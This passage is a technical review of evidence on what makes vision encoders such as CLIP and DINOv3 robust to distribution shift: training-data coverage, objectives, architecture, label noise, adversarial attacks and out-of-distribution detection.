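Fang and colleagues didn't establish what about the data helped. One suspicion was that web collections contain the test images or close copies of them. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection used to reproduce CLIP, while 0.04% have near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set.

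In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this by removing LAION images that closely resembled the test images. For each test image, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that photograph. They measured similarity by comparing the images' CLIP representations. The remaining LAION images resembled the test set no more closely than ImageNet did.

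For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model retrained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ordinary accuracy would score about 14%, so lookalikes account for roughly 5 points of CLIP's original 36-point lead.

But the procedure left most sketches in the training set. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the procedure deletes similar sketches of dogs but keeps sketches of cats, and a model can still learn from those how line drawings represent fur and ears. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and a largely overlapping team investigated it the following year.

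Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove every sketch, painting and cartoon from LAION (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, depending mainly on whether the image kept its fine texture. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the whole collection, and set them strictly enough that about 98% of the images assigned to a category belonged there. At least 7.9% of LAION images were renditions. The share was still at least 6.4% in the collection from the year before, which had the lookalikes for six test sets removed.

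The sorting produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The team trained the same CLIP model on four collections of 57 million images and tested it on the public test sets after removing misplaced images from them.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
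| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the images more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly affected accuracy on natural images. The objective, the architecture and the amount of data were the same, so the difference must come from the images and their captions. The gap also changed little between 4 million and 57 million images. A model trained only on natural images was typically about 40% as accurate on renditions as one trained on a random sample of the same size.

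This is the best evidence for the strict form of the data view, but it applies only to renditions. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the natural-only models had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture, and more than models trained on ImageNet. Natural photographs from the web must therefore have some advantage over ImageNet's. They may include more of the odd angles and cluttered rooms found in ObjectNet, or training on them may produce better features in general.

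The 17.8% result is not a complete failure either. Some of it may come from stray renditions, because with 98% precision about a million of the 57 million images could be in the wrong category. But models that had learned from more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for other training methods, and cite Fang and colleagues in support. Their own experiments used only CLIP, so they can't show that a model trained with a purely visual objective on natural images alone would do as badly on renditions.

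### When quantity matters more than variety

Coverage doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because pretraining on photographs of objects such as teapots can help a network recognise animals in pictures from an unfamiliar wildlife camera. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned networks on iWildCam, the wildlife photographs in WILDS, and tested them on pictures from cameras that weren't in the training set. Pretraining on ImageNet's inanimate objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on its animals, and much more than no pretraining. Only about 1% of a sample of ImageNet photographs had labels from both groups, so animals in the background of the object photographs probably don't explain the result.

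The quantity of pretraining data had the largest effect. Pretraining on 25,000 photographs, about a fifth as many as in the fine-tuning set, noticeably improved robustness, while pretraining on 5,000 made almost no difference. Variety mattered surprisingly little. With the total fixed at either 60,000 or 300,000 photographs, using four times as many classes with a quarter as many photographs each had no effect. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into five broad ones weakened the benefit but didn't remove it.

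The type of image did matter, since natural-looking images gave much more robustness than ten times as many computer-generated fractals, though the fractals also helped. This supports the weaker form of the data view, which is that models learn features from photographs of the world that remain useful in places the photographs never showed.

Fang and colleagues ruled out quantity after varying the number of examples from which a model learned its task. Ramanujan and colleagues found that quantity mattered when they varied the number of pretraining examples and kept the task data fixed. More pretraining data can therefore raise the whole line for fine-tuned models, even if more task data only moves a model along it. The evidence from Ramanujan and colleagues comes mainly from one distribution shift and from networks pretrained with labels, so it may not apply to self-supervised encoders.

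### The same web images, with and without captions

By 2025, researchers could compare training objectives on billions of images. Until then, they had mostly trained self-supervised vision models on ImageNet or similar collections, while they trained CLIP models on web data, so comparisons between the two could not separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the data.

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) removed this confound by training CLIP and DINOv2, the successor to DINO, on the same 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, a dataset built to reproduce CLIP's training data. CLIP also used the images' captions, while DINOv2 used the images alone. Both were vision transformers with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers also trained masked autoencoders with up to 5 billion parameters on the images.

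To compare the encoders, they froze each one, connected it to the same language model and trained the language model to answer questions about pictures. The questions came from 16 benchmarks covering general knowledge, spatial detail, and reading text and charts. CLIP largely stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters. DINOv2 kept improving, and from 5 billion parameters it scored higher than CLIP on average, although it was trained without captions. It also clearly outperformed MetaCLIP's own encoder on older tests such as classifying ImageNet photographs and estimating depth.

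When Fan and colleagues trained DINOv2 on ImageNet alone, it did worse on every measure, and larger versions were no better than smaller ones. Much of the apparent advantage of language supervision therefore came from the images paired with the text.

The objective still influenced what the encoders learned. Masked autoencoders were better than DINOv2 at questions about text and charts and worse at the other questions, even though both learned from the same images. This agrees with the theory that reconstruction and joint embedding keep different features. It's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the loss itself, because each method used its standard training recipe, including its own way of altering images.

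These tests measure how useful an encoder is across many tasks. They don't compare its accuracy under distribution shift with its ordinary accuracy, so they are more direct evidence that general quality comes from the training data than that robustness does.

### DINOv3 and the problem of simultaneous changes

A few months later, Meta released a self-supervised encoder. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report that it performs about as well as CLIP's descendants on whole-image tasks, such as classification, and much better on tasks that need detail at every point, such as outlining objects. Those descendants include SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which learned from more than 40 billion image-caption pairs. The team also describes robustness to distribution shift as a general strength of self-supervised models.

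It would be a mistake to credit the objective with all of this. DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in at least four ways:

- The main model has 7 billion parameters, while the largest DINOv2 model had about 1 billion.
- It learned from a larger collection, which the team selected automatically from unlabelled images and mixed with some ImageNet photographs.
- Training ran for a million steps with constant settings, followed by a phase at higher resolution.
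- An additional loss, called Gram anchoring, prevents the representations of individual patches from degrading during long training.

If a linear probe classifies paintings or sketches more accurately with DINOv3's features than with DINOv2's, any of these changes could be the cause. The new collection may contain more paintings, in which case the improvement would have the same explanation as CLIP's. A larger model may also make better use of the same paintings. Comparing DINOv3 with Perception Encoder doesn't isolate the cause, because those two models differ in both objective and data.

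DINOv3 shows that strong general-purpose encoders do not need captions. But to attribute its robustness to self-supervision, researchers would have to train the same network on the same images with another objective.

### Changing the loss or the architecture of CLIP

Two papers from 2026 hold the data fixed and change something else. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* replaces CLIP's contrastive loss, InfoNCE, with one called gSAP. InfoNCE compares captions separately for each image, so a similarity of 0.6 may mean a match for one image and a mismatch for another. gSAP sorts all the image-caption pairs in a batch into one list by similarity and rewards the model for ranking every true pair above every false one.

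The loss is based on average precision. For each true pair, this score takes the proportion of true pairs among all pairs ranked at least as high, and averages these proportions. If three pairs are ranked true, false, true, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83. Because the score jumps when two pairs change places, gSAP uses a smooth approximation that the optimiser can use.

The experiment started from OpenAI's pretrained CLIP model and trained it for five more passes through CC12M, a set of 12 million captioned images, with InfoNCE, gSAP or the SigLIP loss. The gSAP version was better at both retrieval and zero-shot classification, in which CLIP compares an image with the class names and needs no labelled examples.

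gSAP would be a counterexample to the data view only if it had more effective robustness than the other two versions, not just higher accuracy. Even then, the test would be limited. All three versions start from weights that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs, so changing the loss at the end of training could have a much smaller effect than changing it from the start.

*CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct challenge by changing the architecture. It replaces both of CLIP's transformers with Mamba networks. A transformer compares every patch of an image with every other patch, whereas a Mamba network scans the patches in sequence and keeps a running summary. One version of CLIMP, trained on CC12M, scored 49.8% on the ImageNet-O test, while a standard CLIP model trained on 2 billion pairs, 167 times as many, scored 42.3%. Shabtay and colleagues conclude that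 architecture can outweigh the scale of the data.

Architecture does seem to matter on ImageNet-O. Among transformers trained on CC12M, a standard one scored 27.7% and one that encodes patch positions differently scored 40.1%. But ImageNet-O is an unusual measure of robustness, because it tests whether a model detects objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On the other four shifted sets, the same version of CLIMP and the best transformer both averaged about 31.5%. The transformer was slightly ahead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

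CLIMP was also more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 43.5% against 40.7% for the best transformer of similar size. Its 2.6-point lead on ImageNet-V2 was about what one would expect from its 2.8-point lead on ImageNet.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the vision network, because the two models had different text encoders. When Shabtay and colleagues gave both vision networks the same transformer-based text encoder, the Mamba network averaged 26.1% across the classification benchmarks and the transformer 27.3%. With a Mamba text encoder for both, the Mamba network averaged 29.6% and the transformer 28.1%. CLIMP is therefore a reason to include architecture in future comparisons, but it does little to weaken the case that robustness to natural shifts comes from the training data.

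### Choosing data is also prior knowledge

Defenders of the other views can accept most of this evidence and still deny that data is an alternative to a prior. Pretraining data is itself a prior in the broad sense, because it affects which solutions a model tends to learn. Someone also has to choose the data. An engineer who adds paintings to a dataset because users may upload paintings relies on the same kind of knowledge as one who distorts colours because colour may be an unreliable cue.

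Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP performed about as well when trained on a subset of 100 million LAION images as on a set twice that size. They chose the images most similar to six ImageNet test sets, so the selection built in knowledge of the tests. Fan and colleagues improved DINOv2's reading of text and charts by raising the proportion of training images that contain text. ImageNet photographs were deliberately mixed into DINOv3's training data. In Fang and colleagues' account, language also helps indirectly, since captions make it easier to assemble a varied collection without assigning every image to a class.

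The kernel analysis of contrastive learning leads to the same conclusion. The positive-pair kernel depends on which images are in the collection as well as on how a program alters them. In the example with coloured circles and squares, adding purple triangles to the collection would extend the kernel to them without changing the loss.

This reply is correct about the word "prior", but it doesn't settle the disagreement. A team with a fixed budget still has to decide whether to look for more varied images, design better views or change the objective. The experiments with renditions suggest that collecting examples of a foreseeable condition is very effective. They are less useful for conditions nobody foresees, because designers can't know which images to add.

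### An experiment that would separate the causes

To settle the matter, researchers would need to vary the data, objective, architecture and image alterations independently and train a model for every combination. The two collections from Mayilvahanan and colleagues would be a good starting point. One contains 57 million natural images, and the other has renditions in place of 13 million of them. Combining the two collections with three objectives (a joint-embedding method, masked prediction and CLIP), two architectures and two strengths of alteration gives 24 combinations.

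Researchers would need to train each combination on at least three training-set sizes to fit a line and measure effective robustness, which makes at least 72 training runs. A CLIP run on this scale took Mayilvahanan and colleagues several days on a single machine with four or eight graphics processors, so the experiment would be expensive, but a well-funded laboratory could afford it.

The researchers would then freeze the encoders, train linear probes on labelled photographs that include no renditions, and test the probes on the cleaned sets. They should also test every model on images with misleading backgrounds, because data that covers a new style of image may not stop a probe from relying on the background instead of the animal.

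If the data view is right, adding renditions to the training data should raise accuracy on renditions by a similar amount for every objective and architecture, and models trained only on natural images should all do about equally badly. The natural-only models are the critical test of the rival views, because coverage can't help them. Adding 13 million renditions raised CLIP's accuracy by 23 points. To supply a comparable prior, an objective or architecture would have to recover much of that gain without training on the renditions.

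## Labelled and unlabelled training compared on the same data

To find out what the objective contributes, researchers have to train encoders with and without labels on the same images. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) did this in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* with eight algorithms: SimCLR, SimSiam, BYOL, four kinds of autoencoder and ordinary supervised training. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short vector and learns to reconstruct the image from it. On each dataset, all eight algorithms used the same image alterations, so the alterations can't explain the differences between the algorithms' results.

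The team expected training objectives based on the input to preserve features that are redundant for predicting the labels. They used two artificial datasets, two WILDS datasets, and versions of the WILDS datasets modified to have stronger spurious correlations.

### Two probes on each encoder

A linear probe can fail on shifted data because the encoder has discarded the useful feature, or because the probe relies on a different one. To tell these causes apart, Yuge Shi and colleagues trained two probes on each frozen encoder. An ordinary probe learned from the same data as the encoder, and a shifted-data probe learned from a small labelled sample of the shifted data. They call the difference between the two the linear-head bias:

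head bias = accuracy of the shifted-data probe − accuracy of the ordinary probe,

with both accuracies measured on shifted data. For the pet photographs, a shifted-data probe would learn from a few cats and dogs photographed equally often indoors and outdoors. It could then find the animal if the encoder represents it.

Each image in MNIST-CIFAR, one of the artificial datasets, joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In the training data, a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a plane. In the shifted data, the pairing is random, and the task is to tell cars from planes. The last column below is the first column minus the head bias.

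| Encoder | Shifted-data probe | Head bias (points) | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint embedding, average of three | 86.1% | 34.8 | 51.3% |
| Autoencoders, average of four | 79.9% | 29.3 | 50.6% |
| Supervised | 51.5% | 0.8 | 50.7% |

All three kinds of encoder perform at chance with the ordinary probe. With the shifted-data probe, the encoders trained without labels do much better than the supervised one, because they kept information about the vehicle that the supervised encoder lost, at least in any form that a linear classifier can use.

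The ordinary probes could hardly have done better. During training the digit and the vehicle always agree, so the labels don't show which of them matters. In the shifted data the digit and the vehicle disagree half the time, and a prediction can then match only one of them. The accuracies for digits and vehicles can therefore add up to at most 150%. The ordinary probes were at least 98% accurate on the digits, so they could be at most 52% accurate on the vehicles.

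The other artificial dataset, CdSprites, contains three shapes, each with its own colour in training. On shifted data with random colours, the shifted-data probes identified the shape with 82.7% accuracy for joint embedding, 52.5% for autoencoders and 44.0% for supervised training. Subtracting the head bias brings all three to about 33%, which is again chance. Accuracy among the joint-embedding methods ranged from 69.2% for SimSiam to 91.1% for BYOL.

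### The advantage depends on a correlation without exceptions

Yuge Shi and colleagues then weakened the link between colour and shape in the training data. When the correlation was 0.75 or less, the shifted-data probes identified the shapes perfectly on both the joint-embedding and the supervised encoders. On the autoencoders, their accuracy stayed at about 50% at every correlation.

The supervised encoder improved because colour alone no longer gave the right label every time, which made shape worth learning. The pet photographs also contain exceptions, so these results are weak evidence that a self-supervised encoder would represent the animals better than a supervised one.

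MNIST-CIFAR was also a favourable test for joint embedding. The researchers altered the digit and the photograph separately before joining them, so every view contained both. Under the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, both would count as content, which the encoder should keep. By contrast, a random crop of a pet photograph may show only the lawn, so that the two views share the background but not the animal.

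### Tissue slides and satellite images

The results on realistic data were mixed. The task in Camelyon17 is to detect cancer in tissue slides, and the task in FMoW is to identify the building or land use in satellite images. FMoW scores are again for the worst-performing region. The shifted-data probes were trained on 10% of the shifted test images and tested on the other 90%.

In the modified versions, the team selected training images so that where an image came from predicted its label. With two hospitals and a correlation of 1, for example, one hospital would supply only healthy tissue and the other only tumours.

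| Dataset | Joint embedding | Autoencoders | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, original | 89.8% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| Camelyon17, correlation 0.5 | 85.7% | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Camelyon17, correlation 1 | 80.9% | 83.1% | 73.4% |
| FMoW, original | 29.6% | 22.8% | 35.6% |
| FMoW, correlation 0.5 | 30.0% | 20.5% | 32.3% |
| FMoW, correlation 1 | 26.9% | 18.3% | 25.7% |

On the original Camelyon17, joint embedding led supervised training by 3 points. This lead is small relative to the standard deviation between runs, which was 1 to 2 points, and it came mainly from SimCLR (92.7%) and BYOL (89.9%). SimSiam, at 86.7%, did no better than supervised training. On the original FMoW, supervised training led by 6 points.

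The supervised encoders lost more accuracy as the spurious correlation grew, which agrees with the results on coloured shapes. On Camelyon17, joint embedding beat supervised training by 7.5 points at a correlation of 1, although BYOL was only about a point ahead. The autoencoders did best. On FMoW, joint embedding went from 6 points behind supervised training to 1.2 points ahead, a lead too small to mean much with three runs per method.

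The choice of probe mattered less here than on the artificial data, and it did not change which method was more accurate on either dataset. On the original Camelyon17, the head bias was 8.8 points for joint embedding and 7.4 for supervised training, so with ordinary probes their accuracies would be 81.0% and 79.4%. On FMoW, they would be 22.3% and 28.7%.

The autoencoders depended much more on labels from the shifted data. Their head bias on Camelyon17 was 31.7 points, so an ordinary probe would be right only 55.2% of the time, close to chance. Their representations contained information about cancer that was useful at the new hospital, but a classifier needed labelled slides from that hospital to use it.

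The training settings may have put the joint-embedding methods at a disadvantage. The team followed the WILDS benchmark and used batches of 32 images, which gives SimCLR only 62 negatives for each positive pair instead of thousands. On Camelyon17, every method made only 10 passes through the data. But the shortage of negatives can't be the whole reason for the low FMoW scores, because BYOL uses no negatives and still reached only 31.3%.

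### A small drop can follow from a low start

Yuge Shi and colleagues also argue that unsupervised encoders are less sensitive to distribution shift. They define shift sensitivity as

*s* = ordinary accuracy of the ordinary probe − shifted accuracy of the shifted-data probe.

On FMoW this was 9.1 points for joint embedding and 37.7 for supervised training. Adding the drop back to the accuracy after the shift gives the accuracy before it:

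| FMoW version | Training | Before the shift | After the shift | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Joint embedding | 38.7% | 29.6% | 9.1 |
| Original | Supervised | 73.3% | 35.6% | 37.7 |
| Correlation 0.5 | Joint embedding | 38.2% | 30.0% | 8.2 |
| Correlation 0.5 | Supervised | 57.4% | 32.3% | 25.1 |
| Correlation 1 | Joint embedding | 36.2% | 26.9% | 9.3 |
| Correlation 1 | Supervised | 38.0% | 25.7% | 12.3 |

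The supervised encoder's accuracy dropped further largely because it was much higher before the shift. At a correlation of 1, where the two kinds of encoder start within 2 points of each other, the drops differ by only 3 points. Yuge Shi and colleagues attribute the shrinking drop for supervised training to lower accuracy before the shift. The same reasoning applies when comparing joint embedding with supervised training.

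A small drop still has some value, because accuracy measured before deployment then better predicts accuracy afterwards. But someone who needs to classify images from the worst region of FMoW should prefer 35.6% to 29.6%.

Shift sensitivity can also hide a failure, because it compares two different probes. The autoencoders on Camelyon17 had a sensitivity of −0.2 points, which suggests that the new hospital did not hurt their performance. With the ordinary probe, they would have fallen from 86.7% to 55.2%.

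The paper uses "effective robustness" to mean the ordinary probe's plain drop in accuracy, where smaller is better. Its figures aren't comparable with effective robustness as Taori and colleagues define it, where larger is better.

### Why other studies found no advantage

Fang and colleagues found little or no effective robustness in joint-embedding encoders, and Ryali and colleagues found that misleading backgrounds caused errors more often in two such encoders than in a supervised network. The classifiers in both studies were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, as the ordinary probes were.

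These results agree with the right-hand column of the MNIST-CIFAR table. A self-supervised encoder may hold a feature that a supervised one has lost, but a classifier trained on biased data may not use it. Which result matters depends on whether labelled examples from the new conditions will be available. If they will, an engineer can use the extra features by retraining only the last layer.

Yuge Shi and colleagues say that Robinson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because they ignored head bias. That can't be the full explanation, because Robinson and colleagues define feature suppression without reference to a head. They also compared contrastive encoders with each other, whereas Shi and colleagues compared them with supervised encoders. A contrastive encoder can suppress some features and still keep more of them than a supervised encoder does.

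### Rotation prediction as an additional task

An earlier line of work added self-supervision to labelled training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, gave an image classifier a second head that performs RotNet's task of identifying how the picture has been rotated. Both heads share the rest of the network, and the total loss is

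L = L(labels) + λ L(rotation),

where λ was 0.5 in most experiments and L(rotation) is an average over the four orientations.

*Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) argues that predicting rotation requires knowledge of shape. Stripes may be enough to recognise a zebra, but they don't show whether it is upside down. The paper offers this as an intuition, without a derivation. According to the summary of the peer reviews on NeurIPS's page for the paper, the reviewers' main concern was the lack of theoretical justification.

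The method needs no extra photographs, but it exposes the shared network to rotated copies that the ordinary classifier never processes. Some of the benefit could come from those copies rather than from predicting the rotation.

### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an input, chosen to make the model get it wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 with attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.

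| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 84.2% | 44.8% |
| Adversarial, with rotation prediction | 83.5% | 50.4% |

Adversarial training, which includes attacked images among the training examples, provided most of the protection. Rotation prediction added 5.6 points, and the benefit grew when attackers were allowed to make larger changes to the images. It added only 1.2 points to TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training. These figures suggest that rotation prediction can supplement a defence, but they don't show that self-supervision protects a network by itself.

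Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, write that models built on self-supervised representations usually lack adversarial robustness. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, give a similar warning about large pretrained vision models, including DINOv2. But their warning is general and their demonstrations use image networks trained on ImageNet, so they don't show whether the training objective makes the problem better or worse.

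The theory of joint embedding suggests why ordinary alterations don't help much against attacks. The loss measures the average disagreement between randomly altered views, whereas an attacker looks for the worst permitted change. An encoder can give nearly the same vector to thousands of random crops of an image and still give a very different one when the image is changed in a direction that random alterations almost never take.

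Nguyen and colleagues derived a bound that contains this worst case. They use an encoder that outputs a Gaussian distribution for each image instead of a single vector, and they prove that

loss under attack ≤ ordinary loss + (M / √2) × √( E[ max KL ] ).

M is the largest loss possible on one example. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution for an altered image is from the distribution for the original. The maximum is over all permitted changes to the image. If M is 3 and the average worst-case divergence is 0.02, an attack can raise the loss by at most 0.3.

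The last term contains no labels, so engineers can reduce it during pretraining, before they know the task. Nguyen and colleagues report that reducing it improved performance under attack compared with earlier methods. Engineers can therefore build in this kind of robustness without labels, but they need a loss term that targets it.

The term can also make classes harder to separate. Suppose a cat photograph and a dog photograph are so similar that a permitted change can turn either into the image halfway between them. The encoder then has to place both close to that intermediate image in representation space, and a classifier may no longer be able to tell them apart.

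### Noise, blur and weather

Random corruptions are less demanding than attacks, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that rotation prediction improved robustness to them without adversarial training. They tested 19 kinds of corruption using CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. Rotation prediction raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 76.9%. Accuracy rose by more than 11 points for both Gaussian noise and glass blur, but fell slightly for JPEG compression.

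Clean accuracy also rose, from 94.7% to 95.5%, although they describe the improvement as hidden from anyone who measures only clean accuracy. If the corruptions reduced every model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor, the rise in clean accuracy alone would account for a rise to 75.6% on the corrupted images. Only 1.3 of the 4.6 points would then be effective robustness. This is a rough estimate, because the real relation between clean accuracy and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C may be different.

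*Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?* (Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues, 2023) tested six joint-embedding methods, which train encoders without labels, on ImageNet-C. All used a frozen ResNet-50 with a linear classifier. DINO had the lowest error on clean photographs, at 24.7%, but SwAV had the lowest average error on corrupted ones, at 70.5% against DINO's 71.5%. SimCLR had the highest error on both, at 33.1% and 76.0%. At the highest corruption severity, all six had similarly high error rates.

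This ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the loss functions, because pretraining lasted from 100 passes through the data for SimSiam to 800 for DINO, and batch sizes ranged from 256 to 4,096.

The paper also lists an average error of 76.7% for a supervised network, which would put all six self-supervised methods slightly ahead. But this number comes from an earlier publication and may be on a different scale, because the benchmark's usual score divides each error by that of an older reference network. On the same scale, the supervised network might do better than the self-supervised methods.

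The figures by corruption type have the same weakness. For pixelation, the supervised figure is 77%, and the self-supervised methods range from 65% to 68%. For fog, the supervised figure is 66%, and the self-supervised methods range from 79% to 90%. Even if the scales differ, this pattern suggests that the self-supervised methods cope relatively well with lost detail and relatively badly with fog.

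### Wrong labels in the training data

Self-supervised pretraining has a more obvious advantage when some of the labels are wrong, because the encoder first learns without labels. Suppose 60% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine classes. Among 100 cat photographs, about 40 are still labelled "cat", and each other label appears on only six or seven. If the encoder has already grouped the cats together, a simple classifier can learn the right label because it is the most common one in the group. A network trained from scratch can instead memorise each photograph's wrong label.

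Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a network on rotation prediction alone and then trained it on the labels and rotations together. The average error across label noise levels, from no noise to completely random labels, fell from 27.4% to 21.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.6% to 47.4% on CIFAR-100.

They also combined rotation prediction with a correction method that uses a small set of labels known to be right. With 5% trusted labels, adding rotation prediction reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 14.6% to 10.5%. Doubling the trusted labels without rotation prediction reduced it only to 11.6%. When all the labels were right, rotation prediction raised the error slightly, by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. Longer training on the labels could remove this increase, but it would also make the network fit any wrong labels.

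That trade-off makes the comparison harder to interpret, because stopping early also protects a network against wrong labels. Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, therefore trained every network for 10 passes through the labelled data. One group of ResNet-18 networks started from random weights, and another was first trained on the same images with SimCLR for 100 passes. The last column below, calculated from the accuracies, is the factor by which SimCLR pretraining multiplied the odds of a correct answer.

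| Wrong labels | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained with SimCLR on the same images | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% | 1.6 |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% | 3.6 |

Pretraining helped even when every label was right, which suggests that 10 passes weren't enough for the networks that started from scratch. At 20% noise, it helped no more than it did with correct labels. The benefit grew at noise levels of 40% and above, which is the evidence for robustness to wrong labels. ImageNet pretraining was slightly better with few wrong labels and much worse with many, although it used far more photographs.

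The extra training time doesn't seem to explain the result. On CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels, Szczecina and colleagues extended the labelled training to 100 passes. The networks trained from scratch reached their best accuracy later and then declined sharply as they fitted the wrong labels. The networks pretrained with only 25 passes of SimCLR reached a higher accuracy and declined more slowly.

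Pretraining helped less when the labelling errors were made by people than when they were random. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators got about 40% of the labels wrong, pretraining raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.7%. With 40% random errors, it had raised accuracy by almost 10 points, though that test used twice as much pretraining. People probably confuse animals that look alike, and an encoder may also place photographs of those animals close together. If so, the neighbours of a mislabelled photograph would often have the same wrong label.

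The effect doesn't depend on one objective. Barlow Twins, which makes views agree while keeping the encoder's outputs from duplicating each other, did slightly worse than SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and better on CIFAR-100. In a test on satellite images with 40% wrong labels, seven objectives for vision transformers scored from 92.2% (the masked autoencoder) to 96.2%, compared with 83.2% for training from scratch. But the paper describes the labelled training in this test as using the test set, which may be a writing error or a flaw in the experiment, so the differences between objectives need confirmation.

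Pretraining on the task's own images also needs enough of them. When the task was to outline objects and there were about 1,500 training images, ImageNet pretraining was clearly better than self-supervision on those images alone. Pretraining on ImageNet first and then using self-supervision on the task's images worked best.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A model can also deal with a shift by detecting unfamiliar inputs and passing them to a person. Researchers call the detection step out-of-distribution detection and usually measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

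Hendrycks and colleagues added the rotation head's errors to a CIFAR-10 classifier's own measure of confidence. A picture is more likely to be unfamiliar if the network predicts its rotation wrongly. The average AUROC over eight kinds of outlier rose from 91.4% to 96.2%. The gain was large for textures (87.9% to 97.4%) and smaller for CIFAR-100 photographs (87.2% to 90.9%), which resemble the training images more closely.

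They also trained networks on a single class and treated the other classes as outliers. On CIFAR-10, a network that predicted rotations and small movements of the image reached 90.1%. A supervised network trained to separate the class from a large outside collection reached 87.3%, so the self-supervised network did better with less data. On 30 ImageNet classes, the self-supervised network reached 85.7% and the supervised network 56.1%.

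The architecture contributed much of the ImageNet result. Rotation prediction alone reached 65.3%, and adding self-attention, which lets a network compare distant parts of an image, raised this to 81.6%. Supervised training reached 56.1% without self-attention, and there is no supervised result with it, so the experiment can't show how much of the 30-point gap comes from the training objective.

Large pretrained encoders now make detection possible without a special training task. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, froze DINOv3 encoders of three sizes and computed the representations of unlabelled familiar images. They then gave each new image the score

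S(*z*) = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ),

where *z* is its representation, μ is the average representation of the familiar images, and Σ describes how those representations vary. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where familiar images vary little. If their standard deviation is 2 along one direction and 0.5 along another, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the score in the first case and 4 in the second.

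| DINOv3 encoder | CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as outliers | 200 ImageNet classes, with SSB-hard as outliers | 200 ImageNet classes, with NINCO as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86.4% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| Base | 92.3% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Large | 97.0% | 86.5% | 90.8% |

The images in SSB-hard and NINCO are hard to detect because they resemble the familiar classes but belong to different ones. Barkley and colleagues also tried a more elaborate detector that examines the representations near each input. Averaged over these two collections, it was 9.3 points worse than the Mahalanobis distance with the small encoder and 0.5 points worse with the large one. They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the encoder improves.

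They found a similar pattern in Qwen3, a family of language models, on a test of detecting user requests outside a known set. AUROC rose from 85.6% with 0.6 billion parameters to 90.3% with 4 billion. On another language test, the much older BERT scored 96.5% and the largest Qwen3 model scored 95.1%, so newer and larger models aren't always better at this.

The comparison shows how useful these representations are, but not that self-supervision is the reason, because it includes no supervised encoder trained on DINOv3's images. The outliers may also be unfamiliar only relative to the reference images, since DINOv3 learned from a huge web collection that may contain many similar pictures. In that case, better detection could be another effect of broad training data.

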